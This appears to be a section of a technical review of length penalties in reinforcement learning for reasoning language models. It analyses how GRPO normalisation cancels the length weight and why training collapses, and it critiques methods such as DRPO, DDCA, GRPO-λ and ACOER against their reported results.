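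The model loses nothing by this if it can vary its behaviour at random. It could always answer the easy question briefly and answer the hard one at length 35% of the time. It would still use 6,000 tokens on average, but would average 1.185 right answers instead of 1.09.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this. When a policy can choose its actions at random, the average outcomes it can attain form a convex set, meaning that any point on the straight line between two attainable outcomes is also attainable. Every point on the Pareto front is then optimal for some choice of weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) had already made a similar point about mixtures of policies. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), any point on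 the front can be reached by mixing at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives, which is two for accuracy and length.

Weighted sums do badly in some experiments, though under conditions that differ from training a reasoning model. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used a game in which a submarine looks for treasure and is penalised for every step. More valuable treasures are farther away, so the game resembles trading accuracy against tokens. It has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, on a front that curves inwards. With eleven different weightings, the weighted sum found only the two extreme solutions. Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from the best value on any objective, found three. Pareto Q-learning, which tracks many trade-offs at once, found nine.

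The weighted-sum agents in that game learned to take the best-scoring action, so they couldn't mix two routes. In a second game, with three objectives and an unknown front, the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarisation. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, likewise built a benchmark with some deliberately non-convex fronts and had their agents act deterministically in testing.

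The convexity result fits language models better because they normally sample their responses, but it concerns averages. A user with one hard question may well prefer a dependable answer of medium length to a 35% chance of a long one, and a weighted sum can miss that compromise.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of the front, and that such parts arise in language-model training because outcomes depend on the model's parameters in a highly non-linear way. The proof is sound where the front is non-convex, but the set of outcomes can be convex even when outcomes depend non-linearly on the parameters.

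A better reason for doubt is that the convexity theorem assumes any policy is available, while a network of limited size can represent only some policies. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) studied this for linear networks that learn several tasks. With enough capacity, the network can do its best on every task at once, and any task weights will lead to that solution. The difficulty arises in smaller networks, where the tasks compete for capacity. Even then, a different algorithm helps only if the front is non-convex or training doesn't reach it. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) notes that in convex problems, no algorithm can beat training to convergence with well-chosen task weights.

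Choosing the weights is still awkward. In the example, the hard question gets a long answer at a $\lambda$ of 0.029 and a brief one at 0.031. A mixture of the two is optimal only at exactly 0.03, where every mixture earns the same reward. Lu and colleagues found that almost all weights lead to a deterministic policy, and they fixed this by adding a term that favours randomness. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, recommend Chebyshev scalarisation instead, because changing its weights moves the solution gradually along the front. The problem should be milder in a large training set, where the answers to different questions switch from long to brief at different values of $\lambda$.

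### How normalisation changes the price of a token

So far, $\lambda$ has been a real price. GRPO changes that when it turns rewards into advantages.

In an all-correct group, every reward is $1-\lambda L_i$. Subtracting the group's mean leaves $-\lambda(L_i-\bar L)$, and the standard deviation of the rewards is $\lambda\sigma_L$, where $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the lengths. The advantage is therefore

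$$A_i=\frac{-\lambda(L_i-\bar L)}{\lambda\,\sigma_L}=-\frac{L_i-\bar L}{\sigma_L}$$

and $\lambda$ has disappeared. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive this for all-correct groups. An all-wrong group gives the same result if the penalty also applies to wrong answers.

If $\lambda$ is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, two correct answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens get rewards of 0.99 and 0.97. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so training discourages the longer answer even though it is correct. Li and colleagues warn that training can also discourage a correct answer when 15 of 16 responses are correct.

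Adding two wrong answers of the same two lengths, with rewards of −0.01 and −0.03, raises the standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.5, because most of the variation now comes from the difference between right and wrong answers. The right answers get advantages of 1.02 and 0.98. Their 2,000-token difference in length now changes the advantage by 0.04, one-fiftieth of the gap of 2 in the all-correct group.

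Lowering $\lambda$ makes the disparity worse:

| λ per 1,000 tokens | Gap between the right answers, all-correct group | Gap between them, mixed group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.39 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.04 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.004 | 500 |

A developer who cuts $\lambda$ to protect accuracy weakens the length penalty only in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so under it the gap at a $\lambda$ of 0.01 would be 0.02 in both groups.

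Dividing by the group's standard deviation does little harm when rewards are only 0 or 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training recommender systems, calculates that in groups of eight the divisor stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. The division can do more harm when rewards are fractional. If 40 people have named items they like, a recommendation that matches one person's choice can get the same advantage as one that matches all 40.

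Training software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this rarely restores the influence of $\lambda$. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives a default of $10^{-6}$. With that constant and a $\lambda$ of 0.01, right answers of 1,000 and 1,002 tokens still get advantages of about ±0.91, so a difference of two tokens matters almost as much as the earlier difference of 2,000.

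Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, contrast groups that mix right and wrong answers, where the standard deviation is typically 0.4 to 0.5, with all-wrong groups, where two responses of different lengths get advantages of ±1 whatever the length weight. They also say that the advantages diverge to infinity as the two lengths converge, but the advantages stay at ±1 as long as the lengths differ at all. In a group of $G$ responses, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$. The penalty per extra token, however, can grow without limit as the lengths converge.

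### The hard question under GRPO

Normalisation can undo the good result that a fixed $\lambda$ gave on the hard question. Suppose the model usually answers it briefly, and a group of eight attempts has seven brief ones and one long one. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the long attempt has the higher expected reward, 0.28 against 0.08, so training should encourage it.

Working through the possible combinations of right and wrong answers gives these average advantages for the long attempt:

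| Length penalty and normalisation | Average advantage of the long attempt |
|---|---|
| No length penalty, GRPO | +0.70 |
| λ = 0.01, mean subtracted but no division | +0.175 |
| λ = 0.01, GRPO | −0.16 |
| λ close to zero, GRPO | −0.06 |

GRPO discourages the long attempt on average, even when $\lambda$ is small, until $\lambda$ is so small that the software's constant dominates. This happens because all eight attempts fail about 29% of the time, and the long one then gets an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight, only for being long. The exact numbers would differ in a real run because this calculation gives all the brief attempts the same length and leaves out length averaging. The calculation also assumes that wrong answers are penalized for their length.

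Wang provides experimental evidence for the cancellation, although with a different reward. Agents performed household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and received a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Raising the bonus's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had no consistent effect on the size of the advantages, and every run ended with a success rate of 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to its level in training without the bonus. The same algebra applies to a length penalty in a group where every answer is wrong, but a length penalty encourages different behaviour from Wang's bonus.

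In ordinary training, $\lambda$ still has some effect through the mixed groups. Chang and colleagues penalised the tokens a model wrote after first reaching its answer, but only if the answer was right. Under GRPO, a coefficient of 0.0005 per token produced shorter responses than one of 0.0002, but accuracy was 4% lower.

The researchers switched to DAPO, which discards groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong, to make the coefficient easier to control. This removes the cancellation, but it also loses comparisons between correct answers to easy questions, where shortening should reduce accuracy the least. DAPO trained faster in their tests. They attribute the speedup to its separate penalty for overlong responses, so it remains unclear whether discarding groups helped.

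Subtracting the mean has a side effect of its own, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes for penalties that apply only to right answers. If $k$ of $G$ responses are right, then before any division by the standard deviation, a right answer has an advantage of

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)-\lambda\left(L_i-\frac{k}{G}\bar L_{\text{right}}\right)$$

Suppose half the responses are right and the right ones average 4,000 tokens. A right answer of 3,000 tokens is shorter than most of its peers, but the formula compares it with 2,000 and penalises it for the extra 1,000. The paper calls this an exaggerated penalty. However, the baseline is the same for every right answer in the group, so it doesn't affect how they compare with each other. It does affect how strongly training favours right answers over wrong ones.

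### Combining the numbers before or after normalisation

Methods that give accuracy and length separate rewards must still combine them eventually, because GRPO needs a single advantage for each token. The dispute is about how and when to combine them.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, compare two common approaches. One adds the weighted rewards and normalises the total. The other normalises each reward separately and then adds the weighted advantages, as GDPO does:

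$$A_i=w_{\text{acc}}A_i^{\text{acc}}+w_{\text{len}}A_i^{\text{len}}$$

In an all-correct group, the accuracy advantage is zero and the length advantage keeps its weight, $w_{\text{len}}$. Combining after normalisation therefore avoids the cancellation.

Their own method, DVAO, starts from the weighted sum of rewards but divides by something else:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{w_{\text{acc}}\,\sigma_{\text{acc}}+w_{\text{len}}\,\sigma_{\text{len}}}$$

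The divisor is at least as large as the standard deviation of the combined reward, so DVAO's advantages are never larger in magnitude than those from normalising the total. They keep the same signs and order within each group. When every answer in a group is correct, $\sigma_{\text{acc}}$ is zero and the length weight cancels again.

Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on maths and averaged the results over five benchmarks:

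| Method | 4B accuracy (%) | 4B within length limit (%) | 8B accuracy (%) | 8B within length limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add rewards, then normalise | 39.0 | 96.4 | 46.3 | 98.7 |
| Normalise, then add advantages | 38.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 | 98.8 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 99.9 |

The order of operations made little difference here, even though only one order preserves the length weight in all-correct groups. DVAO did better on both measures without preserving that weight, so the overall size of the advantages may matter too. The results show only whether responses stayed under a limit, which is a poor test of how much each method penalizes an extra token.

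*SmartThinker* keeps the combined reward but calculates a new $\lambda$ for each group, choosing the largest value at which no correct answer has a negative advantage. Because a group's advantages sum to zero, an all-correct group can meet this condition only if every advantage is zero. Hu and colleagues' formula does this by setting $\lambda$ to zero. *SmartThinker* therefore removes the pressure to be brief from all-correct groups, where plain GRPO applies it most strongly.

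## Length penalties added to the reward, and how they fail

Much of the work since early 2025 copies or tests two penalties that compare a response's length with the lengths of other responses to the same question, so a hard question whose answers are all long doesn't get a bigger penalty than an easy one. Few developers subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Later researchers reported that training with relative penalties like these can discourage right answers just for being long, and that it can collapse, meaning that response length and accuracy suddenly fall together.

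### Two penalties from early 2025

The developers of Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, saw responses grow much longer during reinforcement learning. The longer responses did better, but they were expensive, so the developers added a length reward, which they describe in *Kimi k1.5* (2025). If $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest responses in the group, each response has a length score of

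$$b_i=0.5-\frac{L_i-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}$$

A right answer receives $b_i$ and a wrong one receives $\min(0,b_i)$. The developers multiply the result by a weight and add it to the correctness reward. For responses of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, $b_i$ is +0.5, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.5. The two shorter responses get 0 instead of a bonus if they are wrong, while the two longer ones lose reward whether they are right or wrong. The penalty slowed learning in early tests, so the developers trained without it at first and switched it on later.

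One very long response can weaken this penalty. If a fifth response has 33,000 tokens, the gap in score between the 1,000-token and 5,000-token responses shrinks from 1 to 0.125. *ERR+* (2026) keeps Kimi's rule for wrong answers but tries to fix the outlier problem by standardising the lengths and passing them through a tanh function, which bounds the score between −1 and 1. This hardly helps, because the outlier also inflates the standard deviation. In the same example, the tanh score gap shrinks from about 1.7 to 0.26.

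Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used a correct-only penalty, which leaves the reward of wrong answers at zero:

$$r_i=c_i\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i-\bar L_{\text{right}}}{s_{\text{right}}}\right)\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar L_{\text{right}}$ and $s_{\text{right}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the right answers to that question. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The strength $\alpha$ is below 1, so even a very long right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

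Arora and Zanette trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models for 100 steps on 3,200 maths problems. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, its responses on AIME 2024 shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%. Responses also got shorter with $\alpha$ at zero, so some of the shortening came from reinforcement learning itself. Compared with that run, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 cut token use by 77% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and by 22% on AIME. The strongest setting, 0.4, reduced accuracy noticeably more, and the researchers suspect this was because responses shrank too fast for the model to adapt.

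Arora and Zanette also proved that a model that fully maximises this reward answers every question correctly, provided that it can represent any distribution of responses and can reach a right answer to every question. The proof concerns the end point of training, so it is little help in predicting what happens before then. To compute each response's advantage, they subtracted the average reward of the other responses and did not divide by the standard deviation. When they added the division, as in GRPO, length and accuracy both dropped sharply, which they attributed to $\alpha$ cancelling out in groups where every response was correct.

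Both penalties depend only on relative length. If a group has only two correct answers, one with 1,000 tokens and one with 1,002, Arora and Zanette's formula gives the same difference in reward as it would for 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Kimi's formula does the same when those two are the shortest and longest responses in the group. The reward for being slightly shorter than the rest therefore stays the same size however short the responses become.

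### How a right answer gets a negative advantage

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, argue that length penalties reduce accuracy because they can push a right answer's reward below the group's average, and GRPO then treats that answer as a bad example. In their illustration, three of six responses are right, and a length penalty changes the rewards from [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0] to [0.73, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0]. The third right answer is then below the group's average of 0.255.

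With the penalty, the mean reward is 0.255, so the third right answer, with a reward of 0.2, is now below average. Its advantage falls from +1 to −0.18, using the population standard deviation of 0.30. The paper gives −0.17 because it uses the sample standard deviation.

The arithmetic is correct, but the penalty is unusually strong. The rewards match Arora and Zanette's formula with $\alpha$ equal to 1, a value that their method excludes. The same group looks quite different at 0.4, the highest value they tried:

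| Response | Tokens | Advantage, no penalty | Advantage, α = 1 | Advantage, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,000 | +1.00 | +1.58 | +1.20 |
| Right | 2,500 | +1.00 | +1.15 | +1.07 |
| Right | 4,000 | +1.00 | −0.18 | +0.69 |
| Wrong (three responses) | 2,800 to 3,800 | −1.00 | −0.85 | −0.99 |

In this group, the sign flips only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.9. More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the group is right and the right answers earn $\bar r_{\text{right}}$ on average, the group's mean reward is $p\,\bar r_{\text{right}}$. A right answer therefore has a negative advantage when

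$$r_i<p\,\bar r_{\text{right}}$$

Under Arora and Zanette's penalty, every right answer earns between $1-\alpha$ and 1, so this can't happen unless $p$ is greater than $1-\alpha$. In a group of eight, a right answer can get a negative advantage only if all eight answers are right when $\alpha$ is 0.1, at least seven when it is 0.2, and at least five when it is 0.4. The problem is therefore limited to easy questions, or to penalties far stronger than most developers choose.

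Li, Chen and colleagues give a second example, which uses settings from the original papers and has eight right answers out of ten. All six penalties they tested gave at least one right answer a negative advantage. Arora and Zanette's penalty did this to only one right answer, which had 6,400 tokens and was the longest in the group. Its advantage was −0.02, compared with −0.72 for the wrong answers. HAPO, which compares each response with the shortest right answer found so far, gave negative advantages to six of the eight right answers, though each was only −0.1.

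### The diluted length baseline

The exaggerated penalty that *Think Dense, Not Long* describes is a related complaint about the average that GRPO subtracts. With a correct-only penalty of $\lambda$ per token and a fraction $p$ of the responses right, subtracting the mean leaves a right answer with

$$r_i-\bar r=(1-p)-\lambda\,(L_i-p\,\bar L_{\text{right}})$$

If a quarter of the responses are right ($p = 0.25$) and the right ones average 4,000 tokens, the comparison length $p\,\bar L_{\text{right}}$ is only 1,000 tokens. According to the paper, this dilution of the length baseline should do the most damage on hard questions, where $p$ is small.

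But the formula also contains the term $1-p$, which is large on hard questions. For a right answer of average length, the two terms combine into

$$(1-p)(1-\lambda\bar L_{\text{right}})$$

This is positive as long as the average reward for right answers is above zero. With $\lambda$ at 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, a 4,000-token answer in the example has an advantage of +0.72 before any division by the standard deviation. That advantage would fall to zero only if the penalty reached 0.25 per 1,000 tokens, which would cancel the whole reward for being right.

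A lone right answer among failures is even safer. Suppose it earns $r$ and the other $G-1$ responses earn 0. The mean is $r/G$ and the standard deviation is $r\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the advantage is

$$A=\frac{r-r/G}{r\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1}$$

When only one answer in a group of eight is correct, its reward $r$ cancels out when the advantage is normalized. The correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 however long it is, with or without a length penalty on correct answers.

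A more general objection is that subtracting the same number from every reward in a group doesn't change the direction of the expected update. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so a model can't make every response more likely, and equal pushes on all of them cancel out on average. A diluted comparison length therefore doesn't change how strongly training favors a shorter right answer over a longer one.

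The objection applies to the DRPO example too. Suppose, as in the earlier formula for $S$, that each response's log-probability changes in proportion to its advantage. The chance of a right answer then changes in proportion to the sum of the right answers' advantages, which is 3 without a penalty and 2.54 with the strong penalty. The update makes the 4,000-token answer less likely, but it still makes right answers as a whole more likely, by about 85% as much as without a penalty.

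An experiment in *Think Dense, Not Long* also counts against the dilution argument. The paper's own method, DDCA, compares the lengths of right answers only with one another and weakens the penalty on hard questions. The researchers removed these two features one at a time:

| Version | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.0 | 4,662 | 21.9 | 12,158 |
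| Full DDCA | 86.2 | 3,248 | 26.5 | 9,616 |
| Lengths compared across the whole group | 86.5 | 3,973 | 25.4 | 11,111 |
| Same penalty strength on easy and hard questions | 86.3 | 3,044 | 21.9 | 8,992 |

Including wrong answers in the baseline made responses longer and barely changed accuracy. If wrong answers exaggerated the penalty, as the paper originally complained, responses should have become shorter and less accurate. The paper attributes the result to dilution weakening the pressure to be brief, which is the opposite of that complaint. Weakening the penalty on hard questions made a bigger difference to AIME accuracy, although AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

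### When discouraging right answers does harm

The objection about baselines assumes that the model can move probability from a long right answer to a short one for the same question. But models share their parameters across questions, so if training discourages careful derivations on easy questions, the model may also write fewer of them on hard ones, where it has no short alternative. This would be the reverse of the spillover that lengthens answers to easy questions.

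The argument also applies only to subtracting a mean. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a long correct answer in an all-correct group a large negative advantage, even when the penalty is tiny. The group's advantages sum to zero, so it doesn't help preserve accuracy.

*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the model Metis-1.6, describes this harm in an actual training run. In groups that qualified for the length reward, a right answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median right answer and 0.5 if it was longer. Wrong answers earned 0. If half the right answers count as short, the longer ones have negative advantages whenever

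$$0.5<0.75\,p$$

that is, once more than two-thirds of the group is right. As the model improved, more questions crossed that line. The report attributes the resulting decline to negative advantages on valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens and rules out the cap on response length as the cause.

*Think Dense, Not Long* provides less direct evidence. GRPO with a linear length penalty lowered accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. Starting from DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning, it scored 77.2% there with responses of 224 tokens. A model trained without a length penalty scored 87.2% with 1,424 tokens. On AIME 2025, the scores were closer, at 27.5% with the penalty and 30.8% without it. The two runs also computed advantages differently, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Still, the algebra of all-correct groups predicts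 heavy losses on easy questions, as seen here, while the dilution argument predicts the opposite.

*Think Twice* proposes raising any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero, so that no update directly lowers the probability of a valid derivation. The model still learns to prefer short answers, because making them more likely makes other answers less likely. For example, if an all-correct group has two short answers with advantage +1 and two long ones with advantage −1, the change sets the long answers' advantages to 0 and halves $S$, the pressure on average length.

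### Comparing right answers only with one another

DRPO, short for Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization, gives every right answer a positive weight and makes the weight smaller for longer answers. It starts from a length reward of $1-L/C$, where $C$ is the maximum response length. It then looks for a distribution $P$ over right answers that earns a high length reward without moving too far from $\pi^{+}$, the distribution of right answers that the model already produces:

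$$\max_P\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim P}\left[1-\frac{L(o)}{C}\right]-\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P,\pi^{+})$$

The paper writes $\lambda$ for $\eta$, but it works the opposite way to a length weight, as smaller values favour short answers more strongly. This problem has an exact solution. In a group with $k$ right answers, the weight of right answer $i$ is

$$\omega_i=\frac{e^{-L_i/(\eta C)}}{\frac1k\sum_{j\,\text{right}}e^{-L_j/(\eta C)}}$$

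The constant 1 in the length reward cancels. For the three right answers in the earlier example, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the weights are:

| η | 2,000 tokens | 2,500 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 1.86 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The weights always average 1, so a stronger penalty shifts credit among right answers without reducing their total credit, whereas an ordinary penalty does reduce it. In the example with $\alpha$ equal to 1, an ordinary penalty lowers the sum of the three right answers' advantages, before division by the standard deviation, from 1.5 to 0.765.

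DRPO places these weights in the objective of DisCO, an earlier algorithm that replaces GRPO's advantages:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\omega_i s_i-\tau\log\left(\frac{1}{G-k}\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}e^{s_j/\tau}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in response $i$ and $\tau$ is a constant. Maximising this makes right answers more likely, especially short ones, and wrong answers less likely, especially those that the model currently finds most probable. A separate constraint limits how far each update can move the model.

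Li, Chen and colleagues trained three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on about 40,000 maths problems, with responses capped at 8,000 tokens. On GSM8K, DRPO cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses from 1,563 tokens to 356, a 77% reduction, with a 1.1% loss of accuracy. The next-best method cut them by 68% with a 4.3% loss. Averaged over four benchmarks, DRPO shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses by 51% and reduced accuracy by 2.6%, while Arora and Zanette's penalty shortened them by 38% and reduced accuracy by 7.1%. On logic puzzles, DRPO shortened responses by a third with no loss of accuracy.

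These results are strong, but they don't show that negative advantages caused the other methods' losses. DRPO differs from those methods in its whole training objective as well as in how it treats length. The researchers compared each method with a version of itself that had no length penalty, which only partly controls for the difference in objectives. A cleaner test would change GRPO only by preventing right answers from getting negative advantages. The runs with Arora and Zanette's penalty also used an $\alpha$ of at most 0.4, so the sign flip in the illustration could have occurred only in groups with a high share of right answers.

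DRPO also had trouble with hard questions. The paper's combined score for length and accuracy is the fraction of tokens saved minus ten times the relative loss of accuracy. On AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a negative score at every setting of $\eta$. Its lowest score, −0.73, implies a relative accuracy loss of between 7% and 17%.

DDCA takes a milder approach and keeps ordinary advantages. It passes each right answer's standardised length through a sigmoid, as Arora and Zanette do, to get a length score $u_i$. Its advantage for right answers is

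$$A_i=A_i^{\text{acc}}-\beta\,\frac{k}{G}\left(u_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i,\ j\,\text{right}}u_j\right)$$

The length terms sum to zero across the correct answers, so they leave the total advantage given to those answers unchanged. However, when every answer in a group is correct, $A_i^{\text{acc}}$ is zero, and DDCA still gives the longer answers a negative advantage.

On average over four benchmarks, DDCA raised the smaller distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy from 65.0% to 68.5% and cut its response length from 6,612 tokens to 4,908. Reinforcement learning without a length penalty reached 68.1% with 6,061 tokens, so nearly all of the accuracy gain came from reinforcement learning alone, and DDCA mainly shortened the responses further.

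### Penalising the length of wrong answers

Other researchers attribute collapse to length penalties on wrong answers. If a wrong answer of length $L$ earns $-\lambda L$, a model that cannot solve a question maximises its reward by giving as short a wrong answer as possible. Under GRPO, this incentive is strongest on the hardest questions, because when every answer in a group is wrong, normalisation produces full-sized advantages however small the length term is.

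Lee and colleagues made this argument in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, using groups of 16 responses. If the model solves a question 20% of the time, about 2.8% of its groups will be all wrong; if it never solves the question, every group will be. In mixed groups, with a penalty of 0.01 for a response that fills the 8,192-token limit, wrong answers of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens differ by only about 0.02 in advantage. They argue that this slight pressure adds up over thousands of steps, while all-wrong groups occasionally cause "explosive" updates.

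Their Proposition 1 is meant to prove the explosive part, but the advantages of two wrong answers stay at ±1 and never diverge. The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which writes the size of each advantage as

$$|A|=\frac{|L_1-L_2|}{2\sigma_L}$$

and lets $\sigma_L$ go to zero as if the numerator were fixed. With two responses, $\sigma_L$ is exactly $|L_1-L_2|/2$, so the two shrink together. What remains is a full-sized signal from a tiny difference in length, which gives the model no reason to stop shortening. That could plausibly cause a collapse, but a gradual one.

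To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with a fixed bonus for short right answers and different penalties, $\beta$, on wrong ones. The untrained model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens. Each cell below gives accuracy and average tokens during training:

| Penalty on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
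| β = 0, first run | 88.6% / 4,678 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 84.4% / 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 87.8% / 2,778 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 67.8% / 970 | 59.6% / 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 65.8% / 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 62.8% / 832 | 61.8% / 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 86.8% / 3,874 | 87.6% / 2,912 | 82.8% / 1,812 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

All three runs with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, and Lee and colleagues conclude that even a very small one is enough to cause collapse.

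There is a serious problem with that conclusion. The theory assumes that a wrong answer earns $-\beta L$, but the reward formula printed for these runs gives it

$$-\beta\left(1-\frac{L}{8{,}192}\right)$$

Under this formula, a wrong answer is penalized most when it is short and not at all when it reaches the length limit. If the researchers trained with the formula as printed, they favored long wrong answers over short ones, and the collapses need another explanation. The formula may be a misprint, but the early results fit the printed version. At steps 200, 400 and 600, responses were longest with $\beta$ at 0.10 and shortest with $\beta$ at 0.01, although one run per setting is weak evidence.

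In its broader comparison, the paper reports that all eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six without it. But one of the eight, GRPO-LEAD, has no such signal in the printed formulas, which give every wrong answer a reward of −1. Another, ReCut, gives a wrong answer $-1/L$, so longer wrong answers are penalized less. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), AutoThink also raises the reward of wrong answers as they get longer, to encourage thorough attempts.

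The clearest support comes from a run with the reward $c-0.3L/8{,}192$, which penalises the length of right and wrong answers alike. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.8% at step 400 to 68.0% at the end, while response length fell from 3,279 tokens to 561. The two runs with $\beta$ at zero had the same penalty per token on right answers, but one of them also collapsed, so these runs provide little basis for estimating how much the penalty on wrong answers added to the risk.

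The case for correct-only penalties therefore depends more on the incentive to fail quickly than on these experiments. Lee and colleagues also found that penalties with a fixed threshold were stable, which they attribute to the penalty having zero slope almost everywhere. But GRPO uses only the value of the reward, not its slope. A likelier reason is that once every response is under the threshold, the penalty is the same for all of them and no longer favors shorter ones.

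### Collapse under correct-only penalties

Penalizing length only in correct answers doesn't prevent collapse. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) trained Qwen3-8B by GRPO with Arora and Zanette's version of this penalty, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps.

Their remedy, GRPO-λ, applies the penalty only where the model is doing well. In each batch, it ranks the questions by the share of right answers in their groups. The top 20% keep the length penalty, and the rest earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The λ in the name stands for that 20%, not for a length weight. The researchers averaged the results over four maths benchmarks and one science benchmark:

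| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens compared with the original model | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 100% | 74.1 | 15,326 |
| Penalty on every question, before collapse | 81.9 | 55% | 71.9 | 9,266 |
| Penalty on every question, after collapse | 68.5 | 10% | 32.1 | 2,037 |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4 | 53% | 74.4 | 8,714 |

The collapsed model still scored 94.6% on GSM8K's grade-school problems with only 250 tokens per response, but its brevity severely hurt its accuracy on AIME.

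Negative advantages on right answers are an unlikely cause of this collapse, at least at the start. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, they can occur only when more than 80% of a group is right, and the researchers had chosen training questions that the model solved in two to six of eight attempts. GRPO-λ also keeps the penalty in just the groups where right answers are most likely to get negative advantages. *SmartThinker*, by contrast, removes length pressure from all-correct groups.

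The total amount of length pressure may matter more than where it is applied. Under GRPO-λ, about four-fifths of the groups are rewarded only for correctness, so they can restore useful reasoning that the penalty would otherwise remove. Dai and colleagues report that accuracy was hard to maintain when the penalty covered too large a share of each batch, and that very easy training questions made length collapse quickly. Like Arora and Zanette, they think a model loses accuracy when its responses shrink faster than it can adapt. Light-R1, according to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, caps the reward for shortness to prevent an early "length collapse".

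A weakness of GRPO-λ is that it ranks groups against one another within a batch, so a fifth of them always get the penalty, even if accuracy has fallen in every group. The tests ran for about 100 steps, two and a half times as long as the ordinary penalty lasted but not long enough to rule out a later collapse.

Lee and colleagues call the collapse in their second run with $\beta$ at zero "over-compression". Correct answers of different lengths still earn different rewards, so training can keep favouring the shortest answer in a group after the useful reasoning has gone. Their first such run, which they count as stable, showed signs of the same problem. It still scored 84.4% on MATH-500, but its score on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, about as low as in the collapsed runs.

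Their remedy is ACOER, the Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward. Wrong answers get no length term, and a right answer earns

$$1+\alpha_t\,\frac{\log\big(1+5(1-L/B_t)\big)}{\log 6}$$

The budget $B_t$ is 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The strength $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02, grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% when accuracy has dropped by more than two points over 100 steps. As printed, the logarithm is undefined for a correct answer more than 2% longer than the recent average, unless the 512-token minimum applies, so the software presumably limits it somehow.

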